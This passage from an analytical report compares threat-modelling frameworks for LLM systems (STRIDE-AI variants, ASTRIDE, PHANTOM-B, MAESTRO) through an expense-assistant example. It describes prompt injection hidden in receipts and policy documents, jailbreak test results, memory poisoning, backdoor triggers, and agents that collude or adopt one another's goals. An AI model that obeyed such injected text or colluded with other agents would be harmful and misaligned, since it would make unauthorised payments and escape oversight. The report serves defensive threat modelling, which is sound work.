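Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts using STPA would plausibly draw different control structures from the same documents and find different hazards. They kept their own model abstract because a full one would have been too dense to use. STPA also has no list of attacks, so an analyst who has never heard of prompt injection will struggle to identify it as a cause of an unsafe payment, just as they would with STRIDE's six categories.

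## What happens when STRIDE itself is extended for AI?

Analysts often miss an AI threat because nothing in STRIDE reminds them of it, even though one of the six categories would fit. To fix this, some researchers give STRIDE's letters new meanings for AI, and others add a seventh letter. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) instead offers a separate mnemonic for the LLM parts of a system.

Two unrelated frameworks share the name STRIDE-AI. Mauri and Damiani introduced the older one, which covers machine learning in general, in a 2021 conference paper called *STRIDE-AI* and described it more fully in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022). Cyrille and Schwarz's *STRIDE-AI*, from May 2026, is for generative AI and does not cite the earlier work. Other papers add to the confusion. *ASTRIDE*, for example, lists Mauri and Damiani's framework twice in a comparison table, as if it were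 two, and credits one of them to "Zhou et al."

### Mauri and Damiani's assets and failures

Mauri and Damiani organise the analysis around assets instead of the elements of a data flow diagram. They list what each stage of a model's life uses or produces, from data collection through training, tuning and deployment to maintenance. They analyse 18 assets, including labelled training data, the trained model and its hardware design.

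The analyst carries out a failure mode and effects analysis for each asset, recording what the asset is for, what it must not do, which other assets it depends on, and how it could fail. Some failures can happen without an attacker, such as when raw data doesn't represent the population that the model will deal with.

The analyst then works out which security property each failure would violate and matches that property to a STRIDE threat. Mauri and Damiani redefine all six properties for this purpose.

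| STRIDE threat | Property it violates | Definition for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | The model verifiably produced the output |
| Tampering | Integrity | Unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to information used or produced during the model's life |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced its output |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Using the model reveals nothing except its input and output |
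| Denial of service | Availability | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive the outputs |

They define confidentiality more exactly for training data. Suppose a developer trains a model *F* on a set *f* that contains an entry *e*, then replaces *e* with a random entry *r* and trains a second model, *F′*, on the new set, *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}. The training set is confidential if observing *F* run reveals no more about *e* than observing *F′* run does. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails this test because it labels each new item by copying the label of the most similar training example, so anyone who receives the model also receives its training data.

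### One asset from start to finish

Mauri and Damiani's worked example is a system that predicts equipment failures for Lightsource, a solar energy company. Sensors send power readings to a data logger, which signs them. Lightsource's own servers then add labels and send the data to an outside platform that trains the model. The analysis of this stream of training data has five steps:

1. **Failure.** The stream is labelled data, which fails if enough items are missing, fake or wrongly labelled.
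2. **Properties.** To prevent those failures, labelled data needs integrity and authenticity.
3. **Threats.** Loss of integrity corresponds to tampering, and loss of authenticity to spoofing.
4. **Conditions.** The analyst draws a threat tree for each threat. An attacker could tamper with the stream by adding fake readings or by changing the labels on real ones. The signatures rule out fake readings, so the analyst deletes that branch. They do not protect the labels, which Lightsource adds after the logger has signed the data. For spoofing, an attacker could pose as Lightsource to the training platform, perhaps with a stolen password, or as the platform to Lightsource.
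5. **Priority.** The analyst rates each threat from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, a scheme known as DREAD. Tampering averages 4.4 and spoofing 4.0, both "medium".

The signatures cover the readings but not the labels, which is the useful finding here. An analyst using ordinary STRIDE could find this gap by checking the data flow for tampering, but only if they knew that changing a few labels can corrupt a model. Mauri and Damiani's asset list provides that information.

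The priorities are less reliable. Mauri and Damiani themselves warn that DREAD can give inconsistent results because the ratings are subjective. Tampering and spoofing differ by a total of two points across five ratings, so a second analyst could easily reverse their order.

For the expense assistant, this method would help the provider more than it would help the company, because the provider's analysts would start with labelled data on their list of assets. The company mostly has to analyse a deployed model, and Mauri and Damiani's table assigns all six STRIDE threats to that asset, as ordinary STRIDE does for any process. The 18 assets also don't include text that a model retrieves while answering, such as the expense policy.

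The solar example illustrates the procedure but does not compare it with ordinary STRIDE. Mauri and Damiani also concede that finding threats is little use without guidance on choosing defences, and that there was no set of security controls designed for machine learning. *AegisShield* (2025), a study of threat modelling with generative AI, lists the same limitation.

### Cyrille and Schwarz's new meanings

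Cyrille and Schwarz build a security assessment around their version of STRIDE. The assessment's six phases are defining the scope, finding the assets, modelling threats, assessing vulnerabilities, penetration testing and reporting. A web tool guides the auditor through them and keeps later phases locked until the earlier work is done.

In the threat modelling phase, the analyst maps the data flows and marks "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on them, though the paper does not explain how these differ from ordinary trust boundaries. The analyst checks each boundary against the table below, draws attack trees and uses a risk score to choose defences.

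| Original threat | New meaning | Cyrille and Schwarz's example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A service claims to offer free access to GPT-4 but records the proprietary code that users submit |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | Someone plants a hidden trigger in training data so that the model misclassifies certain inputs |
| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Someone turns off the logs, so nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
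| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Someone queries a medical model repeatedly to reconstruct patient data |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Someone submits inputs designed to use as much energy and time as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt persuades an LLM to produce content that its safety training forbids |

Some of these meanings are much narrower than the originals. An analyst using only this table to look for the six threats identified in the expense assistant with ordinary STRIDE would find the poisoned LLM, the incomplete log and the flood of long uploads covered. But "model impersonation" does not suggest an employee filing claims with a colleague's password, and "model inversion" does not suggest a receipt that makes the LLM reveal its standing instructions, because those instructions aren't training data.

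The unauthorised payment is harder to place. Cyrille and Schwarz classify prompt injection hidden in documents as alignment bypass. But requesting this payment may not go against the LLM's safety training, so the original heading, elevation of privilege, describes the problem better.

### The chatbot test

Cyrille and Schwarz tested a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. It used Llama-3-8b, a small LLM from Meta. They wrote or collected 50 hostile prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each prompt three times. They counted an attack as successful if the chatbot strayed from its job, disclosed its standing instructions or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers judged the replies and settled disagreements by discussion.

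They then stripped markup from retrieved documents and put markers around each email to separate it from the chatbot's instructions. When they repeated the test, the success rate fell from 80% to 15%.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak (asking the LLM to break its rules) | 70% | 10% |
| Payload splitting (spreading an instruction over several fragments) | 90% | 20% |
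| Context manipulation | 80% | 15% |
| Role-play escalation | 85% | 20% |
| Indirect injection through retrieved documents | 75% | 10% |
| Overall | 80% | 15% |

This result measures how well the two defences work, but it provides very little evidence about the threat-modelling method, because nobody analysed the same chatbot with ordinary STRIDE, or with no method, to see whether they would have chosen the same defences. Cyrille and Schwarz say their threat model correctly predicted indirect prompt injection as a critical risk. But they cite earlier research on that attack, so they already knew to look for it in a chatbot that reads strangers' emails.

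The paper also doesn't explain why direct jailbreaks, which a user normally types, fell from 70% to 10% even though both defences apply to retrieved text. Three runs of ten prompts make 30 trials per category, but 75%, 85% and 15% of 30 are not whole numbers. Rounding to the nearest 5% would account for this, but the paper doesn't mention rounding.

In one successful attack, the chatbot replied that it had made a customer an administrator, and it printed a list of users and passwords. The paper's description of the chatbot includes no user database or tool for changing accounts, so the LLM may have invented both the change and the list. The test's rules still count the attack as a success, but revealing invented passwords is much less serious than revealing real ones.

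*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) criticises security tests of this kind for often using a fixed set of attacks and rarely reporting how often a defence blocks legitimate use. A real attacker would study the defended system and adapt. Cyrille and Schwarz do not report any adaptive attacks, or whether the chatbot still handled ordinary emails properly.

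After the changes, they lower the risk score from 20 out of 25 ("critical") to 10 ("medium"). The score multiplies likelihood by impact, and they lowered likelihood from 4 to 2. But their likelihood scale is based on the skill and resources an attack requires, and the prompts that still worked required no more skill than before. At a 15% success rate, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once.

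Cyrille and Schwarz acknowledge that they tested only one chatbot in a sandbox, and that different analysts might score the same risk differently. They plan a study with several assessors.

### ASTRIDE's seventh letter

*ASTRIDE*, published in December 2025, keeps STRIDE's six letters and adds an A for "AI Agent-Specific Attacks". These include prompt injection, poisoning of an agent's memory or context, unsafe use of tools and interference with an agent's reasoning.

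ASTRIDE is also a program that automates the analysis. A user submits a picture of the system, such as a data flow diagram. Three AI models that can interpret images each list threats to the parts they recognise. Another LLM, OpenAI's gpt-oss, compares the lists, resolves conflicts and writes a single threat model with suggested defences.

ASTRIDE's developers generated about 1,200 diagrams with matching lists of threats to train and test the image-reading models. They used two thirds for training and split the rest equally between validation, which tracks progress during training, and final testing. The paper does not report what share of the threats in the roughly 200 test diagrams the models found, or how many false alarms they raised.

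The paper reports training curves and a few examples instead. For one model, errors on the validation diagrams reached up to three times those on the training diagrams. The paper acknowledges this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and may do worse on new ones. The examples show the models' results before and after the extra training. One model initially found only prompt injection. After the training, it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use, and suggested more specific defences.

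Such examples suggest that the extra training helped on the diagrams shown. They don't show whether adding the letter A to STRIDE helped, because the developers did not train a second set of models on ordinary STRIDE. The developers also did not compare the program with human analysts. The paper's table comparing ASTRIDE with other frameworks only records features, such as whether each can read diagrams. The paper gives no accuracy figures to support its claim that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification".

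Even a high score on the test diagrams would need careful interpretation, because the paper describes the records as automatically generated but elsewhere refers to threats annotated by experts. If software produced the answers as well as the diagrams, a high score would show that the models' answers matched the software's, and the software might have missed threats.

### Redefining letters or adding one

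Giving STRIDE's letters new meanings lets a team keep its six-letter checklist, but people can then use the same word to mean different things. Suppose the expense assistant answers promptly but rejects every valid claim. This is denial of service under Mauri and Damiani's definition, because the outputs are useless, but not under Cyrille and Schwarz's, because nobody has exhausted the system's resources.

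Mauri and Damiani stretch denial of service to include badly written requirements, although they say nobody has reported a direct attack on requirements. Yet in the solar example, they discuss an attacker slowing down the model under tampering rather than denial of service. Hernan and colleagues' advice not to argue over labels works once someone has found a threat. Before that, analysts use the labels to decide what to look for, so a confusing definition can cause them to miss a threat.

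Extending a category can also cover a problem that ordinary STRIDE leaves out, such as the expense assistant rejecting a valid train fare by citing an invented rule. Mauri and Damiani say that a model's outputs should reflect its intended purpose, so the invented rule violates their version of availability. But a report of "denial of service" may go to the people who manage server capacity, who can't fix the problem.

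Adding a letter to STRIDE keeps the existing categories unchanged and clearly reminds analysts to consider agents. But ASTRIDE's A is a catch-all that describes the kind of system under attack, while the other six letters describe what goes wrong, such as a loss of confidentiality. Many threats therefore fit under both A and an older letter. For example, a receipt that triggers an unauthorised payment is both an agent-specific attack and elevation of privilege.

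Recording a threat twice does little harm. It is worse if the analyst writes "prompt injection" under A and stops there, because that records how the attacker gets in but not what happens next. Text on a receipt can lead to a leaked instruction or an unauthorised payment, which need different defences, and the original STRIDE letters help the analyst tell them apart.

A team also has to decide where to apply the new letter, because ASTRIDE does not pair A with particular diagram elements. Applying it only to the hosted LLM would raise the expense assistant's total from 63 checks to 64, while applying it to every element and data flow would raise the total to 82. The 64-check option would not apply A to agent threats outside the LLM, such as altered policy documents and an overly permissive payment tool.

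Cyrille and Schwarz's table is safer to use as a list of examples than as a set of definitions. A team could keep Microsoft's broad meaning of spoofing and write "fake model service" beneath it, next to "stolen password". That adds a reminder without losing an existing one, but someone has to keep the examples up to date. STRIDE also still has no letter for agents that collude without an attacker.

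## What is PHANTOM-B, and what does it add to STRIDE?

PHANTOM-B keeps STRIDE's six letters and adds eight prompts for the parts of a system that involve an LLM. A team still analyses the whole system with STRIDE first. Shostack published version 1.0 as a white paper in July 2026 and presented it the following month at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The questions below paraphrase the ones he suggests for each LLM in a diagram.

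| Threat | Meaning | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The LLM treats input as instructions | How could someone do this here? |
| Hallucination | Output conflicts with facts, arithmetic or common sense | What if this happens more than we hope? |
| Anthropomorphization | People attribute human traits or intentions to the LLM | Are we doing this? |
| Non-explainability | Nobody can say why the LLM gave an answer | When must we justify the output, and to whom? |
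| Training issues | Bad data, planted or accidental, has shaped the model | What if the training data has faults? |
| Over-reliance | People accept the LLM's results without enough oversight | What does the LLM decide and control, and does that give attackers more to aim at? |
| Missing security engineering | The team has skipped ordinary security work | Did we do the rest, including threat modelling? |
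| Biases | Output is skewed, for example by race or gender | What biases does the LLM have, and can we accept them for this use? |

The ninth question on Shostack's list is whether the team controls which data the LLM can reach and where that data can end up. It has no letter in PHANTOM-B, so someone working from the mnemonic alone won't be reminded of it. It matters for the expense assistant because every claim involves sending a receipt to the provider, and a pharmacy receipt can reveal an illness. STRIDE's check for information disclosure on that data flow covers the gap.

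### Design choices

The white paper's example is a product that runs Meta's Llama with weights downloaded from Hugging Face. PHANTOM-B applies to the product's front end and Llama, while STRIDE applies to the whole system, including the source of the weights. In the expense assistant, the equivalent parts are the expense application and the hosted LLM, two of the ten elements. The team would add nine questions about one LLM to its 63 STRIDE checks. Shostack compares PHANTOM-B to a photographer's fixed lens, which does one job better than a zoom lens.

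It is also meant only for teams that use a model somebody else has trained. Shostack + Associates' *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes between training a model, running one (for example, from Hugging Face) and calling one through a provider's API. PHANTOM-B is for the last two groups, so the company with the expense assistant can use it. For teams that train models, such as the engineers who build the provider's LLM, the post recommends a risk analysis from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning.

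Shostack intends the letters as prompts and warns that a specific threat may not fit neatly under any of them. He compares them to music genres, which help people make sense of new songs even when a song crosses genres. Hernan and colleagues gave similar advice about STRIDE's labels. An analyst who finds that the LLM applies a false expense rule can record the problem without first deciding whether hallucination or bad training data caused it.

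The white paper lists no defences, because other publications cover them and defences change faster than threats. This keeps the paper short, but a team has to look elsewhere to answer "What are we going to do about it?"

PHANTOM-B's eight threats fit on a wallet card. In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack argues that teams securing AI suffer from too much information. He claims that they can apply his method to any LLM deployment in under an hour, and he bases its format on psychological research into "chunking", or grouping information into units that people can remember. He contrasts the method with lists of common vulnerabilities, which describe what goes wrong with LLMs in general but cannot show how a particular design will fail. The letters are ordered to spell a word, so their order does not rank the threats. The method is free to use and adapt, and a partner of his firm sells the cards.

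### Letters that overlap with STRIDE

Three of the letters mostly lead to threats that already fit into STRIDE, but two of those three still produce something new when applied to the expense assistant.

With STRIDE, the analyst found that text on a receipt could cause an unauthorised payment or a leaked instruction, but only because they already knew about prompt injection. The P in PHANTOM-B supplies that knowledge. Shostack's own example also includes a threat that the STRIDE analysis did not raise, in which someone adds a story to an expense claim about a grandmother who found it better to approve the occasional out-of-policy expense than to lose her employees' loyalty. An LLM with no other controls around it might then approve a stay at the Ritz. A payment tool that refuses unknown payees would allow the payment if the bill was below the ceiling, because the money goes to the employee's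 registered account. A filter that looks for commands might also miss the story, because it gives the LLM no direct order.

The white paper also describes injections that attackers split across several messages to get past filters. These matter less here because the expense assistant handles each receipt separately.

Training issues, the T in PHANTOM-B, overlap with tampering in STRIDE. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), which applies three threat-modelling techniques to a system with generative AI, likewise finds that analysts can handle data poisoning as tampering. But poisoning was easy to overlook in the expense assistant's diagram. PHANTOM-B avoids this problem because the analyst applies its T directly to the LLM. Shostack, citing Souly and colleagues (2025), says it takes roughly 250 documents to poison a model, across a wide range of model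 sizes.

T adds a finding because it also covers bad data that nobody planted. The LLM was presumably trained on many other companies' expense policies, so even without tampering, it might apply a common meal allowance instead of the one in this company's rules. The company can't change the training data, but it can try several models on its own policy before choosing one.

The M in PHANTOM-B, "Missing security engineering", adds no finding to the STRIDE analysis. Shostack calls it "a catch all", and taken literally, it brings back everything his firm says it removed. In its account of the Black Hat talk, the firm says PHANTOM-B leaves out anything that standard security engineering should already catch. Dandy makes the same claim on the firm's blog, in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*.

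The two statements are consistent if M is a check that the team has done its other work, which is how Shostack phrases the question. Such a check could help a team that has rushed to release a chatbot without looking at passwords, permissions or logs. But a team that answers "no" still has a full STRIDE analysis to do, so the promise of "under an hour" holds only for teams that can honestly answer "yes".

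### Letters with no equivalent in STRIDE

The analyst can use the Hallucination category to record that the expense assistant cited an invented rule to reject a valid train fare. Shostack argues that LLMs are always hallucinating, because they produce right and wrong answers by the same process of predicting tokens. If so, a team cannot isolate and fix hallucination like an ordinary bug, and has to check the output from outside the LLM. The expense application could require the LLM to quote a policy passage with every refusal, then use ordinary code to confirm that the passage exists. This would catch invented rules, but not real rules that the LLM misapplied.

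Considering bias reveals a threat that nothing in STRIDE suggests. The LLM might question receipts in some languages more often than others, so that staff who travel to certain countries wait longer for their money. Each decision could look reasonable on its own, and the problem would appear only when someone compared many claims. Shostack gives this as one way to distinguish bias from poisoning, since a poisoned model may misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase. He notes that people will also disagree about bias because they choose different baselines. To test for bias, the company could submit the same expenses with the language or the employee's name changed and compare how often the LLM refuses them.

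Non-explainability partly overlaps with repudiation. The STRIDE analysis showed that the log should keep the exact text behind each payment. Under N, the analyst also considers who might demand a reason, such as a tax inspector or an employee appealing against a refusal. A complete log would show what went into the LLM and what came out, but not why the LLM produced that output. Recording the LLM's explanation doesn't solve this. Shostack warns that an LLM will produce a plausible account of its earlier work whether or not it is accurate.

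Shostack (2026), in *Appsec roundup*, supports this with Anthropic research that he reads as showing that a model's written reasoning does not accurately reflect its calculations. The company reviewing the claims therefore can't treat the LLM's stated reason as evidence in an appeal. It would do better to have ordinary code apply fixed rules, such as meal limits, and record which rule each claim broke, so that fewer of the LLM's decisions need explaining.

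Checking for anthropomorphization can reveal a weak control. Suppose the standing instructions include "Never pay an account outside the company", and the team has counted this sentence as protection, as it might with a human clerk. In Shostack's view, an LLM feels no guilt or remorse that would make it obey, so the sentence only makes some outputs more or less likely. Every rule that exists only in the instructions therefore also needs to be enforced elsewhere, such as in the payment tool. STRIDE per element would not readily expose this problem, because the fault lies in what the team believes about the LLM.

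SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that Dwayne McDaniel of the security company GitGuardian raised the same concern in a talk that week. He argued that people treat AI agents like humans and so give them access keys as they give staff passwords, without checking what the agents are trying to do.

Over-reliance differs from anthropomorphization in its motive. People who over-rely on an LLM may know that it is software, but accept its results because doing so saves money or time, or lets them avoid responsibility. In the expense assistant's diagram, nobody checks a payment before the bank carries it out, and STRIDE doesn't lead the analyst to consider whether somebody should.

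Finance staff could approve each payment as a safeguard, but they can over-rely on the LLM too. Shostack's roundup discusses an essay by Ignacio Cofone on the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused some 26,000 families of fraud and the government resigned. Civil servants had reviewed every case that an algorithm flagged, and the families had a formal right of appeal. A finance officer with 300 claims to approve before lunch could fail in the same way. The company could add a few bad claims to the queue to see how many the reviewers catch.

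The Dutch algorithm was not an LLM, so over-reliance is a risk with automated decisions generally. The O prompt could therefore also be useful for parts of a system that PHANTOM-B leaves out.

### Should a mistake count as a threat?

Only prompt injection and deliberate poisoning require an attacker. Hallucination, bias and non-explainability come from how LLMs work, while anthropomorphization, over-reliance and missing security engineering are mistakes by the people who design or use the system. A security team might reasonably object that these belong in a design review or a training course.

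Shostack included them deliberately. He wrote on the Shostack + Associates blog, in a preview of his talk, that what goes wrong with LLMs seems "a little different than attacks". The firm's white papers page describes PHANTOM-B as covering threats at the technical, design and business layers. His choice also fits the four questions, none of which uses the word "threat".

Including mistakes is reasonable, since the company loses the same money whatever the cause. The wording of the prompts is a bigger problem. Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as a possible undesirable event, whereas over-reliance is a reason why an event, such as a wrong payment, goes unnoticed. An analyst who writes only "over-reliance" has not yet found anything a colleague could fix.

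Some of the questions are also too easy to dismiss. A team can answer "no" to "Are we anthropomorphizing?" and move on, and people who are doing it may be the least likely to notice. "How could someone prompt inject?" is better because it is worded as if there is a way, so the team has to look for it. "Which of our rules exist only as sentences in the LLM's instructions?" would be harder to dismiss than the anthropomorphizing question, and any engineer could check the answer.

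Shostack (2026), in *The Pentagon, China, AI and PHANTOM-B*, tries to show that the O prompt can lead to practical changes. He discusses a CNN story that the US military nearly acted against a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. An analyst had prepared the report with the help of a chatbot, which misidentified the ship's cargo. Officials discovered the error just before the planned operation. Shostack suggests that considering over-reliance could have led to checkpoints, such as requiring the analyst to confirm the key facts or state which parts came from AI.

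Those checkpoints seem sensible, but the example is hypothetical and chosen with hindsight. They would have helped only if someone had threat-modelled the process of writing intelligence reports and known that analysts were using chatbots for it. An employee who opens a chatbot in a browser may not appear on any data flow diagram. Shostack also worked only from CNN's account and acknowledged that some facts were unclear.

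### Memory, tools and groups of agents

No letter in PHANTOM-B stands for an agent's memory. In Help Net Security's interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco researcher Idan Habler discusses MemoryTrap, a since-fixed attack that planted text in the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One poisoned item could spread to later sessions, other users and subagents (helpers that carry out part of a task). Habler recommends recording where each memory came from, giving it an expiry date and requiring explicit authorisation for it.

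Suppose the company gives the expense assistant a shared memory of past decisions. Someone submits a receipt with a note that a certain hotel is approved for all staff, and the LLM saves the note. A month later, it approves a colleague's claim for the same hotel. The P prompt would lead an analyst to the first receipt, but nothing in the mnemonic would lead them from there to the memory. STRIDE would, as long as the team draws the memory as a data store.

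PHANTOM-B has no letter for tools either, although its over-reliance question covers what the LLM controls, and Shostack says this question is especially important for agents. He also points out that ordinary data flow diagrams can already show the software that connects an LLM to its tools. This is a fair answer for the payment tool, which STRIDE covers well. But PHANTOM-B on its own would be a poor way to analyse an agent, because the permissions that determine how much harm the agent can do are mostly outside the part of the diagram that PHANTOM-B covers.

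Neither mnemonic deals well with groups of agents. An analyst applies PHANTOM-B to each LLM separately, so it has the same weakness as STRIDE per element. In the Hugging Face incident, agents exchanged messages and adopted one another's goals, so examining a single agent would not have revealed the whole problem. Shostack + Associates' commentary on the incident instead emphasises anthropomorphization, over-reliance on benchmarks, and more output than staff could judge. It suggests, apparently in jest, that a future version may need a letter for chasing benchmark scores, but does not propose one for agents that influence each other.

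### Claims about what LLMs cannot do

The white paper describes LLMs as "shockingly bad at math". This is out of date for the strongest LLMs of 2026, which can solve very hard mathematics problems. A cheaper model used to read receipts may still add up a hotel bill incorrectly, so ordinary code should do the sums.

This remark could mislead a team about what to test, although the case for the letter H does not depend on it. If the LLM adds up 500 receipts correctly, the team may decide that hallucination is no longer a concern, even though the same LLM could still cite an expense rule that does not exist.

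Shostack's claim about negative instructions also needs evidence. In the white paper, he only wonders whether telling an LLM not to do something might make it more likely to do it. His firm's summary of the Black Hat talk states more firmly that such instructions "tend to backfire", but neither source gives a measurement. The finding about the expense assistant doesn't depend on this claim, because an instruction that usually works is still not an enforced limit on payments.

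### Evidence from use

In its May 2026 announcement, *PHANTOM-B goes to Black Hat*, Shostack + Associates already called the tool "practical and validated". The firm says that it tried the method first on its own projects and then with global banks and hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), and that it held back earlier versions because they were not good enough. This suggests that demanding clients have used the method, but the firm does not report how many teams took part, what they found or how long they took, and it does not compare them with teams that used STRIDE alone. The white paper thanks Loren Kohnfelder, who co-wrote the original STRIDE memo, for feedback, but this does not imply that he endorses the method.

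There is little comment on PHANTOM-B from outside the firm. Security Arsenal's *Hugging Face Supply-Chain Attack & PHANTOM-B* (2026) praises the idea of a short, usable method, based on an interview Shostack gave to the news site Dark Reading. It does not apply the eight letters to a system, but recommends four questions of its own: where a model or dataset came from, what happens when software loads it, what it can reach, and what it does with untrusted input. These overlap with prompt injection, training issues and the question about what an LLM controls. They leave out hallucination, anthropomorphization, non-explainability and bias, which are four of the five letters that, when applied to the expense assistant, produced findings with no natural place in STRIDE.

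## What do layered frameworks such as MAESTRO add?

An analyst applies PHANTOM-B to each LLM separately and uses STRIDE for an agent's tools, memory and interactions with other agents. MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) covers all of these in one analysis. Huang, who runs an AI training and consulting firm and co-chairs the Cloud Security Alliance's working groups on AI safety, published it in February 2025. The analyst sorts the parts of a system into seven layers, checks each layer against a list of threats, and then looks for attacks that cross from one layer into another.

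### Seven layers and six steps

The table gives two of Huang's threats for each layer and shows where the parts of the expense assistant would go.

| Layer | Two typical threats | Part of the expense assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | A hidden trigger in the model; someone copies the model by querying it | Hosted LLM |
| 2. Data operations | Someone alters stored data; someone plants malicious material where the retrieval software will find it | Policy documents, claims store, retrieval software |
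| 3. Agent frameworks | Malicious code in a software library; inputs that exploit weak checking | The code that calls the LLM and acts on its replies |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Malicious code in the packaged software that runs the agent; denial of service | The company's servers |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs expose sensitive data; false monitoring data hides an incident | Log and reports |
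| 6. Security and compliance | Attackers evade an AI security tool; the tool protects some systems less than others | Logins, bank credentials, payment limits |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | One agent impersonates another; someone manipulates an agent into misusing its tools | Employees, finance staff, bank |

Layer 6 applies across the other six. Huang assumes that a company also uses AI agents as security tools, and all seven threats he lists for this layer concern those agents. The company with the expense assistant uses no such agents, so the list doesn't help its analyst check the logins and payment limits that belong in this layer.

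The analysis has six steps:

1. **Decomposition.** The team assigns the system's components to layers and describes what each agent can do, what its goals are and what it interacts with.
2. **Threats within layers.** It goes through the list for each layer and adapts the entries to its own system.
3. **Threats across layers.** It considers how a weakness in one layer could affect the others.
4. **Risk.** It rates each threat by likelihood and impact.
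5. **Defences.** It plans how to deal with the most serious threats.
6. **Implementation and monitoring.** It builds the defences, watches for new threats and updates the model as the system changes.

Most of this would be familiar to a team that already uses PASTA or the four questions. MAESTRO differs in its lists in step 2 and its search for connections in step 3.

### How much is new in the threat lists?

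The seven lists have 50 entries in total, and six use the name of a STRIDE category. Denial of service appears four times, against data systems, agent frameworks, infrastructure and the evaluation process. Data tampering and repudiation appear once each. Most of the other entries also fit a STRIDE category, under different names.

| STRIDE category | Entries | Example from Huang's lists |
|---|---|---|
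| Tampering | 18 | Someone adds malicious agents to a registry |
| Elevation of privilege | 8 | Someone gets an agent to misuse its tools |
| Information disclosure | 6 | Someone works out whether a record was in the training data |
| Denial of service | 5 | Someone floods the servers that an agent runs on |
| Spoofing | 3 | A malicious agent poses as a legitimate service |
| Repudiation | 3 | Nobody can trace an action back to the agent that took it |
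| No clear category | 5 | An agent's description overstates what it can do |
| Too broad to classify | 2 | Weaknesses in the software that connects agents to other systems |

Some of these choices are debatable. Hijacking a company's servers to mine cryptocurrency counts here as denial of service because it slows down the agents, but elevation of privilege would also fit. Another analyst would put several entries in different categories, but the total of 43 that fit somewhere in STRIDE would not change much.

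The entries without a clear category are overstated descriptions, biased AI security tools, security tools that break privacy rules, fake reviews of malicious agents and abuse of an agent's pricing. LINDDUN already covers breaches of privacy rules under non-compliance. Only overstated descriptions are likely to matter to the expense assistant, for instance if the provider claims that its LLM can read receipts in every language.

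Placing a familiar category at a particular layer can still be useful. An analyst who knows what tampering means may not think of tampering with the data a monitoring system relies on until they see it listed in layer 5. But some threats are listed more than once. Poisoned training data appears in layers 1 and 2, and again in layer 6 for security agents. Model extraction appears in the same three layers.

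None of the 50 entries names prompt injection. Huang mentions it only later, in a discussion of eight common agent designs, as the threat to a chatbot with few constraints. The lists also omit hallucination and the harmful collusion between agents that he criticises older methods for missing. An analyst who relied only on the layer lists could therefore miss prompt injection, which caused two of the six threats in the first STRIDE analysis of the expense assistant.

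Huang lists five threats that cross layers. Four are standard concerns in network security: compromised suppliers, movement from one breached system to another, privilege escalation and data leaks. The fifth, "goal misalignment cascades", in which one agent's faulty goal spreads to others, is an addition. It describes part of what happened in the Hugging Face incident, and neither STRIDE nor PHANTOM-B has a heading for it.

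### From a blog post to a playbook

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, took up the framework two months later. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the organisation's existing list of agent threats to systems in which several agents work together. Its case studies, which use MAESTRO's layers, cover an agent that processes expense claims, a group of agents that trade cryptocurrency, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting LLMs to tools.

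In February 2026, the GitHub project Agentic Threat Modeling (2026) published a playbook that turns the guide into a repeatable procedure. It has ten phases instead of Huang's six steps. Much like PASTA, it begins with the business context and ends with the remaining risk and a written report. Two phases bring back the classical techniques of mapping trust boundaries and tracing important data through the system. In another, the team checks the source code for the planned defences, which helps answer "Did we do a good job?"

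The playbook also has more threats than Huang's post. It starts from OWASP's 15 numbered threats and adds 30 more, plus 12 "blindspots". Agentic Threat Modeling's *Threat Taxonomy* says that the additional numbers are its own and not part of OWASP's official list. One blindspot is a tool whose description changes after the company has approved it. Another is a flood of harmless log entries that buries the evidence of an attack. An analyst who checks a log only for deleted records might miss it.

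The analyst fills in a card for each threat. According to Agentic Threat Modeling's *Templates*, the card records the layers involved, the affected components, what an attacker needs, the likely impact and the defences. It also has a field for the STRIDE category, which allows only the six original letters. Keeping this field makes sense because the project describes MAESTRO as a complement to STRIDE, but some of the playbook's threats fit none of the six well.

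The project's own comparison with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of software flaws, helps to identify these. Agentic Threat Modeling found no equivalent there for five threats:

- An LLM's false output spreads through a system.
- An LLM treats identical inputs differently.
- An agent produces more decisions than human reviewers can check.
- People trust an AI system's output too much.
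- Several agents cause harm together without anyone having planned it.

PHANTOM-B's hallucination and over-reliance prompts cover many of the same problems, but they don't directly address inconsistent decisions or harmful group behaviour. In the cryptocurrency case study, agents that react independently to the same market signals cause a token's price to crash. This can happen without any agent exceeding its permissions, so an analyst who examines each agent separately might find nothing wrong. The card would still require a STRIDE letter for this threat.

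The playbook tells teams to treat every channel between agents as a trust boundary, even inside a single deployment. This is sensible for channels the team knows about, but a team following the rule would not have put OpenAI's improvised message board on its diagram, because the agents created that channel themselves.

### A poisoned policy document

Suppose an attacker poses as a conference organiser and sends the company a price list. Finance staff add it to the policy documents so the expense assistant can recognise the correct fees. In one sentence of the list, the attacker tells the company to pay fees directly to the organiser's account, but gives their own account number.

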